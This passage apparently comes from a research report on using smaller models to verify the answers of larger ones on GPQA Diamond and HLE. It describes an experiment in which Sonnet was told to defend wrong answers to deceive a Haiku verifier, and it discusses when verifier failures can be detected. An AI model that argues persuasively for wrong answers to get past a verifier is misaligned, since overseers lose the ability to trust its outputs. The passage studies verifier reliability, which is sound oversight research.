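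A verifier can sometimes catch errors without knowing the answer, for example when one step of a calculation doesn't follow from the one before. As a verifier, GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 15 of GPT-5.4's answers to the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond, and all were right. With so few cases, the error rate among accepted answers could still be as high as 18%.

Deliberate errors may be easier to catch than honest ones. When Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every GPQA Diamond question, Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, or 9% when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model, compared with 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes. The difference could be due to chance, but a likely reason is that the deliberate errors covered every question, including easy ones, whereas honest mistakes are concentrated on hard questions, which the verifier may not understand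 either. Testing on invented errors could therefore underestimate *a*.

Detecting the failure on HLE requires comparing the accuracy of accepted answers with that of the rest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison requires labels, although Sedoc and colleagues describe the failure as a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If an agent updates medical records, for instance, someone with medical knowledge has to label the test cases before the developer can tell whether the verifier can judge them.
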